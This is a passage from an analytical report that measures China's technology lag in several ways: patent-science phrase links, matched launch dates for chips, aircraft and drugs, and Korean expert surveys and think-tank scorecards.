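| Source of the matching science, 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | 26% | 17% |
| Only papers in the most-cited journals | 27% | 22% |
| Pairs of phrases that occur together | 33% | 14% |
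| Combinations of four or more phrases | 41% | 12% |

Translation could have exaggerated China's share if Chinese patents and papers used the same unusual English terms. To check this, the researchers compared the texts of the Chinese and American filings for inventions that had both. China's share was 23% using the translated Chinese text and 21% using the American text, so translation seems to make little difference.

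Because a country can write many papers about an idea that began elsewhere, Chen and Esposito also traced each phrase to the first paper that used it. Among phrases more than ten years old when the patent application appeared, the United States originated 41% and China 3% in 2025, and these shares had barely changed since 2000. Among newer phrases, China's share rose from 7% to 46% over the same period, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%. China passed the United States on this measure in 2017. But most phrases in Chinese patents are old, so Chinese inventors still rely mainly on ideas that began abroad, even though Chinese scientists now write many papers about them.

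A shared phrase shows that a patent and a paper deal with related knowledge, but not that the inventor learned from the paper. If an engineer in Shenzhen read only the 25 American papers on layered oxides, the resulting patent would still add more to China's total than to America's. China's share also rises automatically under this method as its scientists publish more. The United States published the most papers in the sample until 2018, and China later overtook it, so the 2021 crossing may partly reflect the growth of Chinese science rather than any change in what inventors read. However, earlier research found that phrase links agreed well with what research managers said about their laboratories' reliance on science, including for patents that cited no papers.

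The figures for new phrases avoid some of this problem, but universities often patent their own research, so Chinese patents will contain phrases that Chinese scientists coined. A high share of new phrases from China could be normal for a large country, and we can't tell whether 46% is remarkable without the same calculation for American patents. The method also assigns each paper to the country of its last author's institution, so a paper whose last author runs a laboratory in Beijing counts as Chinese even if that scientist trained in California. It doesn't count knowledge that came with a hired engineer or a purchased machine.

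These studies give different dates for when China began to rely mainly on its own knowledge. By Boeing and colleagues' text measure, the share of Chinese patents that mattered more than American ones for the direction of Chinese innovation rose from about 30% in 2000 to just under 60% in 2010. Chen and Esposito date the change to 2017 for new ideas and 2021 for all phrases. These dates don't show when China reached the frontier, because an isolated country could rely entirely on its own science and still be decades behind.

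For AI patents, Chen and Esposito found that China's share of the matching science had passed America's by 2025. The same was true of semiconductors and six other fields that the American government considers critical, but not of biotechnology, quantum technology or high-performance computing. The AI result needs more caution than most of the others because the sample includes only papers in established journals, whereas AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and leading laboratories keep some of it secret. The papers also come from a January 2024 snapshot, so the 2025 figure leaves out nearly two years of AI research.

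## Product launches: chips, aircraft and medicines

A product launch is stronger evidence of ability than a patent, because customers and rivals can buy the product, test it and take it apart. Launch dates also give a direct measure of the lag. When a follower launches a product that performs as well as one the leader launched earlier, the time between the two launches is the follower's lag on the date of its launch. Such a pair is called a matched launch.

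### Pairing products and dates

To measure the lag, an analyst defines a performance class and subtracts the date of the leader's first product made in volume in that class from the date of the follower's. Repeating this for each generation shows whether the lag is shrinking, as Samsung's did in memory chips in the 1980s. If the leader takes three years to reach its next generation and the follower takes two and a half, the lag falls by half a year. Evaluators of AI models use release dates in much the same way.

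Matched launches measure the follower's lag when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a year every year until the follower's next launch. A firm that matches a five-year-old product today and takes three years to launch its next one will be eight years behind just before that launch. Its lag over the period averages six and a half years, a year and a half more than the lag measured on launch day.

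The launch date can refer to any of several events. In mid-2014 SMIC, China's largest foundry (a maker of chips to other firms' designs), announced a plan to make phone processors for the American designer Qualcomm on its 28-nanometre process. In December, SMIC (2014) reported that it had made the processors. The following August, more than a year after the plan was announced, SMIC (2015) announced that they were in mainstream phones. As with trains, announcements are the weakest choice. Volume production is the best, but it has no agreed threshold. SMIC, for example, described its 14-nanometre process as being in mass production when it brought in 1% of wafer revenue. The analyst should use the same event for both firms.

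Equal performance also doesn't mean equal cost. In chipmaking much of the cost depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work:

cost per working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

If a wafer of 400 chips costs $10,000 to make, a foundry with a 90% yield spends $28 per working chip and one with a 40% yield spends $63. A buyer who tests the finished chips will find no difference. The second foundry has matched the product, but it couldn't sell at the first one's price without a loss or a subsidy.

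### Logic chips from 28 to 5 nanometres

Logic chips do calculations, while memory chips store data. Foundries name each generation of logic process by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. These lengths no longer match the size of any part of the chip, so two processes called "7 nm" can differ.

TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry, is the natural leader to compare with SMIC. TSMC dates its 28 nm process to 2011 and its 5 nm process to 2020. Its *An Innovation Pioneer* dates volume production at 7 nm to the second quarter of 2018. TSMC's *Market/Business Summary* lists an improved 16 nm process in high-volume production in 2015, but TSMC wasn't clearly first in that class. Shen (2015) reported in *Samsung announces mass production of 14nm FinFET mobile chips* that Samsung was mass-producing a comparable 14 nm process by February of that year.

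| Class | Leader's volume production | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | August 2015, in phones | about 4 years |
| 14 or 16 nm | 2015 | fourth quarter of 2019 | 4 to 5 years |
| 7 nm | second quarter of 2018 | September 2023, in a phone | just over 5 years |
| Improved 7 nm | 2020 | late 2025, in a phone | about 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | not by December 2026 | at least 6 years |

SMIC's 7 nm date is debatable. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* describes an earlier chip, which became public in mid-2022 and would cut the lag to about four years. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, thought this chip might be a step towards a "true 7nm process" with scaled-down memory as well as logic. A mining chip repeats one simple calculation and needs little memory. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* identifies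 the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro as the first from SMIC's 7 nm generation to hold a complete phone system, which makes it the fairer match for what TSMC was selling in 2018.

A lag of four to five years therefore describes SMIC's record from 2015 to 2025 fairly well, though the lag was growing. SMIC took a little over four years to go from 28 to 14 nm and almost four more to reach 7 nm, while the leaders took about four years and about three years for the same steps. The table uses factory dates for TSMC but phone dates for SMIC, which adds a few months to the lag in some rows. When phone dates are used for both, the lag was a little over three years at 28 nm, nearly five at 14 nm and five at 7 nm, so it grew more than the table shows.

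The pattern does not hold at 5 nm. Huawei's Kirin 9030, on sale since late 2025, uses SMIC's newest process, called N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, though some observers had expected it to be a 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) used an electron microscope to measure cross-sections of the Kirin chip and a chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. It found 113 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and 108 million on N6. Since N6 went into production in 2020, the lag was about five years. An earlier TSMC process, N7+, had about the same density as N6 and dates from 2019, so six years is also defensible.

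TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in the quarter the Kirin 9030 went on sale, putting TSMC three generations ahead of SMIC. TSMC had been two generations ahead at each of SMIC's three earlier launches in the table.

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with one more step, which they estimate would give 138 million transistors per square millimetre. But they expect that step to be harder than the last one, which took over two years. If the next step takes at least as long, the process will arrive in 2028 or later, more than seven years after TSMC's.

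### Export controls, yield and the price of density

The finest chip patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy the machines that produce it. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines, and export rules have also kept the most precise of those out of China since 2023. To make lines finer than its machines can print in one pass, SMIC prints a coarse pattern and then splits each line into two or four by adding and etching away layers. Each extra step costs money and can introduce errors.

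The densest wiring layer on SMIC's N+3 needs quadruple patterning, whereas N6 needs only double patterning. The lines in that N+3 layer are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Intel's newest processors. N+3's transistor density is 38% lower than that of Intel's densest design option, but defining the class by line spacing alone would put SMIC ahead. Ahmad and Wagner use the spacing comparison in their title but call it cherry-picked.

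TSMC's N6 is also cheap enough for phones that sell for around $100, and the N6 chip in the comparison came from that market. SMIC's equivalent goes into Huawei's flagship phones. So SMIC is further behind in cost than its five-year lag in density indicates, though outsiders can't measure the cost gap well because foundries keep their yields secret.

Yield also affects which products a follower can launch first. A common approximation is:

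yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.5, the yield would be 87% for the N6 chip in the teardown, which measures 0.29 square centimetres, 50% for the Kirin 9030, at 1.4, and 5% for an AI processor of 6 square centimetres. A foundry with many defects can therefore launch a small chip long before a large one on the same process, so a matched launch in phones doesn't imply that the lag is the same for AI chips.

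The Kirin 9030 Pro also shows how much the choice of performance measure matters, even for a single chip.

| Measure | Leader's product used for comparison | Lag in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | TSMC's N6, 2020 | about 5 years |
| Graphics speed, in one test | Apple's A16, 2022 | about 3 years |
| Speed of the fastest processor core | Apple's M1, 2020, which is still 57% faster | more than 5 years |

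Huawei is even further behind in energy efficiency. One of Apple's current low-power cores does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Customers might accept Huawei's lower efficiency in a phone with a bigger battery, but it would be expensive in a data centre.

The measured lag, which includes the effect of export controls on chipmaking machines, is the right figure for what China can manufacture. It understates the skill of SMIC's engineers, who reached N6's density with worse tools. It also makes SMIC look more competitive than it is, because Huawei has been cut off from TSMC since late 2020 and will buy from SMIC at yields and prices that a customer with a choice would refuse. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* adds that SMIC's earlier 7 nm process is said to be a close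 copy of TSMC's, in which case part of the catch-up was imitation.

Huawei's position changed abruptly with the export controls. In 2020 it was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process, alongside Apple, so its phone chips were hardly behind in manufacturing. The SMIC chip it launched in 2023 used a process a generation older than the one it had sold three years before, because Huawei had lost access to TSMC, not because Chinese chip design had declined. Comparing launch dates for matched finished chips combines the designer's lag with the foundry's, and Huawei's figures up to 2020 excluded the lag of Chinese foundries because a foreign foundry made its chips.

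The newest evidence is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). It consists of two stacked chips joined by short vertical connections instead of long wires. Huawei claims 55% more transistors per unit of area at the same process node (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the previous chip and 238 million for the new one (*华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝*, 2026).

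These numbers aren't directly comparable with TSMC's. Huawei's figure of 155 million for the older chip is well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner measured for its process. They also point out that Huawei counts the transistors in all layers but divides by the area of the footprint alone. When the area of both layers is counted, the two-layer chip has about 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, fewer than its predecessor. That would make sense if one layer uses N+3 and the other the older N+2, as an analyst cited by IT之家 concluded from photographs. Applying Huawei's method to a stacked AMD chip planned for 2026 gives 460 million, far above the 295 million that Huawei hopes to reach in 2031.

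The stacking may still have made a better phone chip. Huawei says that, at equal performance, the graphics part uses 58% less power and the fast processor cores 41% less. IT之家 also reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates the gap between Huawei's mobile chips and Apple's fell from about four years to about three. If that is right, Huawei gained a year through design and packaging while SMIC's process did not advance. The chip does not change SMIC's 5 nm date, and its lag at 5 nm is still growing.

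### Memory chips

The Chinese challenger in memory chips is CXMT, which makes DRAM. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT chips in some of the most expensive versions of Huawei's late-2025 phone and Samsung chips in others, so Huawei evidently considered the two interchangeable. Both were LPDDR5X, a type of DRAM that phones first used in early 2022. CXMT was therefore almost four years behind by the product standard.

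CXMT was further behind in its manufacturing process. Its memory density was roughly that of the generation called 1z, which its rivals introduced in 2019. Samsung's chips in the same phone came from the next generation, 1a, which had been in volume production since 2022. CXMT's lag in density was therefore about six years for this phone, but nearer five counting from about the start of 2025, when it began selling other memory made with the same process. The lower density matters more to CXMT than to the phone's owner, because it means CXMT gets less memory from each wafer.

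### The C919 and its engines

China's single-aisle airliner, the C919, carried its first paying passengers in May 2023. Airbus's A320neo, its closest equivalent, had entered service a little over seven years earlier, in January 2016.

That figure makes the manufacturer, state-owned Comac, look more advanced than it is. The A320neo is a 1980s airliner with new engines, which provide most of its fuel saving. The C919 uses a version of one of those engines, made by CFM, a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran. Much of the C919's parity with the A320neo therefore comes from a shared foreign supplier, and the seven years largely measure how long Comac took to build an airframe around CFM's engine. The American government suspended licences for exporting these engines to Comac in May 2025 and restored them in July. A Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, was still being tested that year.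 An airliner with Chinese engines is therefore a censored case, with a lag of more than ten years behind the A320neo so far.

The A320neo is also a loose match in range, at over 6,000 km compared with about 4,000 km for the standard C919. Compared with the original A320, which entered service in 1988, the C919 lags by 35 years. That comparison seems too harsh for an aircraft with modern engines and electronics, but it is better for judging when a Chinese firm first built a competitive airframe of this size.

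Requiring volume production changes the result again. Airbus delivered more than 100 A320neo-family aircraft in 2017, the second year of deliveries, while Comac delivered about 15 C919s in 2025. If the threshold is 100 deliveries a year, Comac had not reached it by the end of 2025 and was at least eight years behind Airbus. Most of Comac's customers were Chinese state-controlled airlines, and the C919 still had no European safety certificate. As with high-speed trains, the launch in China is therefore weak evidence of what foreign buyers would choose.

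None of these lags is the catch-up duration. Shanghai factories began assembling McDonnell Douglas airliners under a 1985 contract. Counting from that contract, as for trains, the C919 took 38 years to enter service, far longer than any of the rail durations. Counting from Comac's founding in 2008 would give 15 years.

### Medicines: from copies to first in class

Medicines suit the method well because regulators publish each drug's approval date and most modern drugs act on a known target in the body. Chinese companies long specialised in generics, copies of drugs whose patents had expired. In the 2010s more of them developed new molecules against targets that had already proved worthwhile for a foreign drug. A first-in-class drug is the first to work in a particular way.

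| Class of drug | First approval anywhere | First approval of the Chinese drug | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer pills that block EGFR | gefitinib, July 2002 | icotinib, June 2011 | 9 years |
| Antibodies that block PD-1, a brake on immune cells | nivolumab, July 2014 | toripalimab, December 2018 | 4.5 years |
| Blood cancer pills that block BTK | ibrutinib, November 2013 | zanubrutinib, November 2019 | 6 years |
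| Antibodies that block PD-1 and CTLA-4 together | none earlier | cadonilimab, June 2022 | first |
| Antibodies that block PD-1 and VEGF together | none earlier | ivonescimab, May 2024 | first |

These are some of the industry's best-known successes, and a random sample of Chinese drugs would look worse. The lag also depends heavily on where a drug is approved. Toripalimab reached the American market only in October 2023, nine years after the first drug of its kind there, partly because American regulators wanted more evidence than trials run only in China could provide.

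The lag for zanubrutinib, a drug that blocks the protein BTK, depends on how its class is defined. Its developer, BeiGene, started in Beijing and moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2025. Ibrutinib was the first drug to block BTK, but it also acts on other proteins, which causes side effects. Acalabrutinib, a more selective pill now sold by AstraZeneca, arrived in October 2017. Zanubrutinib was only two years behind if the class is limited to this second generation.

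A head-to-head trial can then test whether the products are equal, which buyers of chips and aircraft can seldom do as rigorously. BeiGene's ALPINE trial randomly assigned 652 patients to zanubrutinib or ibrutinib. All had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, or a closely related lymphoma, that had returned or resisted treatment. After two years, 78% of the zanubrutinib group were alive and their disease had not progressed, compared with 66% of the ibrutinib group. Atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm problem, was also less common with zanubrutinib. In an earlier trial in a rarer blood cancer, 28% of patients responded strongly to zanubrutinib, compared with 19% for ibrutinib, but the difference could have been due to chance.

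A Chinese firm launched six years late and had the better drug. The trial gives a score gap in its favour, but others had already found the target and shown that blocking it worked.

Two other measures, drugs in development and licensing deals, cover the whole industry. By the usual commercial counts, China's share of the world's drugs in development rose from about 4% in 2015 to around 30% in 2025. This measure has the same weakness as a raw patent count, because most candidates fail and many Chinese ones aim at the same few targets. A licensing deal is more like a patent granted abroad, because an outsider has examined the drug and paid for it. About three in ten of the large deals that multinational drug companies signed in 2024 were for Chinese drugs, up from almost none five years earlier. The upfront payment is a better measure than a deal's headline value. Summit, an American company,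 licensed ivonescimab from its Chinese developer, Akeso, in 2022 for up to $5 billion, of which $500 million was upfront. Even a large payment may partly reflect how cheaply and quickly Chinese firms can run early trials.

### Why a first launch is different

ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* distinguishes three meanings of being innovative: doing well in advanced industries, even by copying; scoring well on indicators such as patents; and winning market share with products that are new to the world, or nearly so. It uses the third, which seems right for dating when an industry took the lead, except that including nearly new products means fast followers also count as leaders.

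A follower knows that its product can work and that people will buy it, because the leader has already taken both risks. That knowledge can help it cut its lag to a few months and still leave it with no way of choosing what to develop next. Chinese carmaking had this problem. Li and Lazonick describe how Shanghai Volkswagen introduced the Santana in 1985 and by 2000 was making 92% of it from local parts. The factory had mastered the car, but it was still an old German model. When the partners developed a new version, Volkswagen ran the project in Brazil, and only ten Chinese engineers took part.

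Launching a product first isn't enough to show leadership either, because sometimes the product was discovered abroad and sometimes nobody else wanted it. China was the first country to approve roxadustat, a new kind of anaemia drug, in 2018, but an American company had discovered it. Dorzagliatin, a first-in-class diabetes drug that China approved in 2022, belongs to a Chinese company that had licensed it from Roche of Switzerland.

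A good test of leadership is whether the former leaders start to follow. In a 2024 trial, the Chinese drug ivonescimab beat Merck's Keytruda, the world's best-selling cancer drug, at delaying the progression of lung cancer. Merck and Pfizer then each paid more than $500 million upfront for similar antibodies from other Chinese companies. The trial did not settle the drug's medical value, because all the patients were in China and delaying a cancer isn't the same as extending lives. But Western companies were now following Chinese ones in this class of drug, and in any matched pair of launches the Chinese product will come first.

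A Chinese company can take the lead in one class of product while the rest of the industry stays where it was. Huawei launched the first phone on general sale that folds in three in September 2024, 15 months before Samsung launched its own in December 2025. Huawei did this with a processor from a foundry that was about five years behind.

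## Expert surveys and national scorecards

Launch dates exist only for products on sale, and analysts have to collect them one product class at a time. A government that wants to compare more than a hundred technologies, some still in laboratories, can ask experts instead. South Korea's science ministry does this and publishes how many years each major economy is behind the leader. These figures rest largely on opinion, even though they are given in years like the lags measured for chips and medicines, and two official surveys can give very different answers.

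### The South Korean survey

Every two years the ministry compares the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. The 2024 round covered 136 technologies in 11 fields, from farming to defence. It combined an analysis of papers and patents with a survey of 1,180 experts, according to Chinascope's *South Korea Falls Further Behind China in Core Technology Race* (2026), which summarises a Yonhap news agency report.

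The experts take part in a Delphi survey, in which the organisers repeat the questionnaire so that opinions can converge (이, 홍 and 김, 2014). This stops a few eminent people from dominating, but it is hard to get experts to participate actively.

The survey reports each country's level as a percentage of the leader's, and its gap in years. In 2024 the United States led, at 100%, and the EU came second with 93.8%. China's level was 86.8%, just above Japan's 86.2%, while South Korea came last with 82.8%.

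| | Level, 2020 | Level, 2022 | Level, 2024 | Years behind the US, 2022 | Years behind the US, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.0% | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| South Korea | 80.1% | 81.5% | 82.8% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The 2020 levels come from 张 (2024), *韩国公布数据:11个国家重点科技领域发展水平首次被中国赶超*, and China's gaps in years come from The Star's *China extends tech lead over South Korea and surpasses Japan*.

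Press reports have misstated some of these numbers. Some give China 86.2% for 2022, but the ministry released a figure of 82.6%, up 2.6 points from 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The US Leads in Technology Level*. The 86.2% may be Japan's level in 2024, or a mistake for the 86.5% that China scored in 2022 on a subset of 50 strategic technologies. The English text of Financial News' *The Widening Technology Gap Between South Korea and China* (2026) puts South Korea 0.7 years ahead of China in 2024, but the gaps it quotes, 2.8 and 2.1 years, show that South Korea was behind.

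If the gaps measure how many years ago the United States was at China's current level, China covered 2.9 years of American progress between 2022 and 2024, so it was moving about 45% faster than the United States. At that pace, China would take almost five years to close the remaining 2.1-year gap. On the 50 strategic technologies, its gap fell from 2.2 years to 1.4, which implies parity a little sooner.

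Those dates deserve little weight because the ministry changes its list of technologies between rounds. It attributed South Korea's lower scores in two fields in 2022 to such changes. They could also explain part of China's rise since 2020.

### What the experts mean by years

The lag used for chips and medicines is the number of years since the leader was at the follower's current level. The gap in the Korean surveys is instead the number of years a country needs to catch up with the leader, as described in the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国の経済安全保障政策動向* (2025), which reprints the ministry's 2022 results.

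That wording allows several answers. The follower in the first section is five years behind the leader and advances 25% faster. It would reach the leader's present level in four years but take 20 to catch up, so an expert could defend an answer of four, five or 20 years. Few experts can have meant the time needed to catch up, because China's three-year gap in 2022 would then have been a forecast of parity in 2025.

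| Field, 2022 | China's level | Years behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 94.3% | 0.9 |
| Next-generation communications | 93.5% | 0.6 |
| Chips and displays | 84.4% | 1.9 |
| Next-generation nuclear power | 83.0% | 4.5 |
| Advanced robots and manufacturing | 82.9% | 2.5 |
| Space, aviation and marine | 79.2% | 5.8 |
| Advanced biotechnology | 78.1% | 2.6 |

(In AI, the experts put China at 90.9% and 1.3 years behind.)

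Nuclear power and robots have almost the same level but very different gaps in years, which is reasonable because reactors take much longer to develop. South Korea's gaps are harder to explain. It had the same level as China in biotechnology (78.1%) and nuclear power (83.0%) but longer gaps, of 3.1 and 5.0 years. If the gap measures how long ago the leader was at a country's current level, two countries at the same level must have the same gap. Either the answers were inconsistent, or the experts expected China to progress faster from the same point.

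### A second survey with a different answer

South Korea's industrial research agency, KEIT, runs its own survey. According to its *2023년 산업기술수준조사 결과보고서* (2024), 2,722 of the 11,310 specialists invited filled in a web questionnaire in autumn 2023. They named the leading country in each of 281 technologies, then estimated the other countries' levels and how long each would need to catch up. KEIT then ran a second round with 253 experts who had volunteered, and collected written opinions from 48 reviewers.

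| | Level | Years behind the US |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, ministry, 2022 | 81.5% | 3.2 |
| South Korea, KEIT, 2023 | 88.0% | 0.9 |
| China, ministry, 2022 | 82.6% | 3.0 |
| China, KEIT, 2023 | 83.0% | 1.2 |

The two surveys even differ on which country was ahead, partly because KEIT covers industrial technologies such as cars, displays and textiles, while the ministry's survey includes defence and space. KEIT also averages each country's results and then resets the best average to zero years. The United States led in only 17 of KEIT's 25 fields, so the reset probably makes the other countries look closer to the frontier than they are.

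In both surveys, China's level is about 17 points below the leader's, but KEIT's respondents put the gap at 1.2 years and the ministry's put it at three. Nobody can tell which conversion from points to years is right without a record of when the leader passed each level.

The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Healthcare Industry Technology Lags US by 2.5 Years* reports that a third official survey, of health technology in 2022, put South Korea at 79.4% and 2.5 years behind the US. A Korean lag from one survey therefore can't be compared with a Chinese lag from another.

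Comparing rounds of the same survey is safer. In KEIT's survey, South Korea's gap stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 years from 2013 to 2019, then shrank to 0.8 years in 2021. By 2023 the gap had widened to 0.9 years, even though South Korea's level had risen by another 1.1 points. That 0.1-year change is too small to interpret, but the drop in 2021 may be real.

The respondents also have a reason to make their own field look behind, because the government uses both surveys to set research priorities. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Industrial Technology Level 0.9 Years Behind the US* reports that 47.6% of KEIT's experts favoured more research spending as a way to close the gap, up from 30.8% in 2019. But that incentive can't explain why KEIT's gaps are so much smaller than the ministry's.

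### Checking the experts against markets and products

The most striking change in the ministry's survey was in batteries, where South Korea went from 0.9 years ahead of China in 2022 to 0.2 years behind in 2024. Yet the Chinese company CATL had been the largest maker of electric-car batteries since 2017.

Sales outside China fit the experts' timing better. According to JST, South Korean firms held 49% of that market in 2023 and Chinese firms 34%. In the first quarter of 2024, CATL passed South Korea's LG Energy Solution there, with 27.5% against 25.7%. The experts may have waited for Chinese batteries to succeed abroad before changing their minds. If so, the survey is not fully independent of the market-share evidence. The answer also depends on the type of battery, since South Korean firms concentrated on nickel-based cells, which store more energy for their weight, and Chinese firms on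 cheaper iron-based ones.

KEIT's respondents were slower to credit China, and in late 2023 they didn't name it as the leader in any of the 281 technologies. They put South Korea first in liquid-crystal display panels, although Samsung had stopped making them in 2022. China had passed South Korea in display revenue in 2021 and had 47.9% of the world market by 2023. South Korean firms may have kept better technology after losing the market, but the respondents were probably also relying on old reputations, since they didn't rank China first in anything.

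In chips, by contrast, experts may have put China too far ahead. The Korea Times (2025) reports that 39 South Korean experts surveyed by KISTEP, a government research-planning institute, rated China above South Korea in every key area of chip technology. In dense and resistance-based memory, they scored China at 94.1% and South Korea at 90.9%. Yet in the products that Huawei was buying in 2025, China's CXMT was still about five or six years behind in memory density. The two findings are compatible only if the experts were judging research more than production. Resistance-based memory has a small market, so there is little production to judge.

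The size of the panel matters too. A rough margin of error for an average is:

margin of error = 2 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of experts)

Suppose experts' estimates of the difference between two countries have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 39 experts, the margin of error would be 3.2 points, the same as China's lead in memory. If each of the ministry's 1,180 experts rated one technology, each technology would have about nine ratings and a margin of almost 7 points. The margin for the overall average would be 0.6 points, the same as China's lead over Japan in 2024. China's lead over South Korea in chips and displays that year, 91.5% to 91.2%, is too small to show that China was ahead.

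A larger panel doesn't correct mistakes that the experts share or make up for a competitor missing from the comparison. The ministry's comparison leaves out Taiwan, home of the leading chip foundry, so a country's distance from the United States in chips doesn't show how far it is from the frontier.

### Sector ratings by ITIF

ITIF, an American think tank, rated ten Chinese industries in studies it compiled in 2024. Its researchers examined individual companies, interviewed experts and analyzed data on papers and patents. They judged China to be ahead in nuclear power, at or near the front in electric cars and batteries, and behind in chips, machine tools, medicines and chemicals. ITIF expected Chinese firms to match or overtake Western ones in most advanced industries within about a decade.

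On advanced logic chips, ITIF put China about five years behind in volume production, which agrees with the launch dates. On nuclear power, it contradicts the South Korean experts, who put China 4.5 years behind the United States in 2022. ITIF put the United States 10 to 15 years behind China in the ability to deploy fourth-generation reactors at scale. The experts were rating technology, which can be excellent even in a country that builds very few reactors, while ITIF was rating the capacity to build.

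The main weakness of ITIF's ratings is that its researchers combined the evidence by judgement rather than by a fixed rule. Where possible, they picked companies at random from a European list of the firms that spend the most on research worldwide, but only successful firms get onto that list. ITIF also campaigns for a stronger American industrial policy, and a strong China helps its case. Its chip rating suggests that this didn't lead it to exaggerate China's strength in every industry.

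### Counting highly cited papers

The Critical Technology Tracker, produced by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, counts papers rather than relying on opinion. For each technology, it calculates each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers over a five-year period. In 2003–2007, the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies and China in three. In 2019–2023, China led in 57 and the United States in seven. In a December 2025 update, China led in 66 of 74.

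ASPI applies a consistent rule to two decades of data, which neither the surveys nor ITIF can offer. However, the rule measures research, and ASPI presents the results as a guide to future capability. Research and current capability can differ widely. For example, China produced nearly half of the most-cited papers on advanced aircraft engines in 2018–2022, but its C919 airliner still flies with foreign engines.

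The tracker also favors countries with more researchers, since they tend to have more papers in the top 10%. Researchers who cite their compatriots can raise the count further, as happens with patents. A lead in 66 technologies can't be converted into years, because nobody knows whether a lead in papers will become a lead in products, or how long that would take.

### Made in China 2025

In 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten sectors, including chips, aircraft, ships and electric cars. Its supporting documents set hundreds of targets, which assessors can compare with actual results.

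The South China Morning Post found in 2024 that China had met more than 86% of over 260 targets in its Made in China 2025 plan. Bloomberg applied a harder test the same year, assessing whether China was globally competitive in 13 technologies. It found China leading in five and catching up quickly in seven. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China reported in 2025 that the country had become dominant in ships, high-speed rail and electric cars but had fallen short in aircraft and advanced robots.

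The first figure sounds much more impressive than the second, mainly because meeting a target isn't the same as leading. Many targets were for domestic firms' share of the Chinese market, which a government can raise by keeping foreign firms out. The targets also varied greatly in difficulty, but a count of targets met weights them equally. Chinese brands were supposed to sell three million electric and plug-in cars a year by 2025, and they passed that target about three years early. The plan also called for China to supply 70% of its own chips, but most estimates put the real share well under half.

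## What the lags look like side by side

Solar panels took seven years on one measure and 21 on another, so a comparison of industries needs the same endpoints for all of them. Two are practical. The first is the year Chinese firms together first outsold those of any other country, counting sales in China. The second is the year of their first frontier product, one at least as good as the best available anywhere. Wind turbines, flat-panel displays, consumer drones and nuclear reactors still need dates before the comparison can include them.

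### Wind, displays, drones and reactors

Goldwind, the largest Chinese maker of wind turbines, was founded in 1998. Lewis, who studies Chinese energy policy, says it started with licences from two German firms, Jacobs and REpower. She notes that a licensor may license only outdated models or forbid exports.

By 2010 China was installing nearly half of the world's new wind capacity. *Catch-up dynamics in early industry lifecycle stages* (Binz, Gosens and colleagues, 2020) puts Chinese makers' share of their home market at more than 95%, so Chinese firms led as a group after 12 years. A single Chinese firm took longer to come first. Wood Mackenzie's *Goldwind captures the top spot for global wind turbine supply* dates this to 2022, after 24 years, when Goldwind installed 12.5 gigawatts (GW) and Denmark's Vestas 11.8 GW, and describes it as a first for a Chinese maker. But an industry chronology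 published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, records that the consultancy FTI had already ranked Goldwind first before Vestas overtook it in the 2016 ranking, which would make the lag 17 years.

Chinese turbine makers still don't lead abroad. In 2025 the world's five largest turbine suppliers were all Chinese, according to BalticWind.EU's *GWEC record 178 GW of wind capacity installed in 2025*, and BloombergNEF (2026) puts Chinese makers in the top six places. But together they installed only 9.3 GW outside China, less than Vestas did alone (12.9 GW). The best candidate for a frontier product is the 16-megawatt offshore turbine that Goldwind and a state power company connected to the grid in July 2023, when it was the largest in operation. Size is a crude test of whether a turbine is at the frontier, because buyers also care how often it breaks down.

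In displays, the Chinese firm BOE bought the flat-panel business of South Korea's Hynix in early 2003. That June, the Korean business took a 25% stake in a new BOE panel company in Beijing, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service. BOE passed South Korea's LG Display in large liquid-crystal panels in the third quarter of 2017, by 21.7% to 19.3% (Xu, 2017, *China's BOE Surpasses LG to Become World's Leading Large-Sized LCD Display Maker*). CDRinfo (2019), in *China's BOE to Become Top FPD Supplier This Year*, reports a forecast that BOE would lead in capacity for all flat panels in 2019. China passed South Korea in display revenue in 2021.

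BOE reached the frontier in liquid-crystal panels, by then an ageing technology, in December 2017. That month it opened the first factory for the industry's largest glass sheets, about 3 by 3.4 metres. In OLED panels, where each pixel makes its own light, ITIF dates China's lead in output to the first quarter of 2024.

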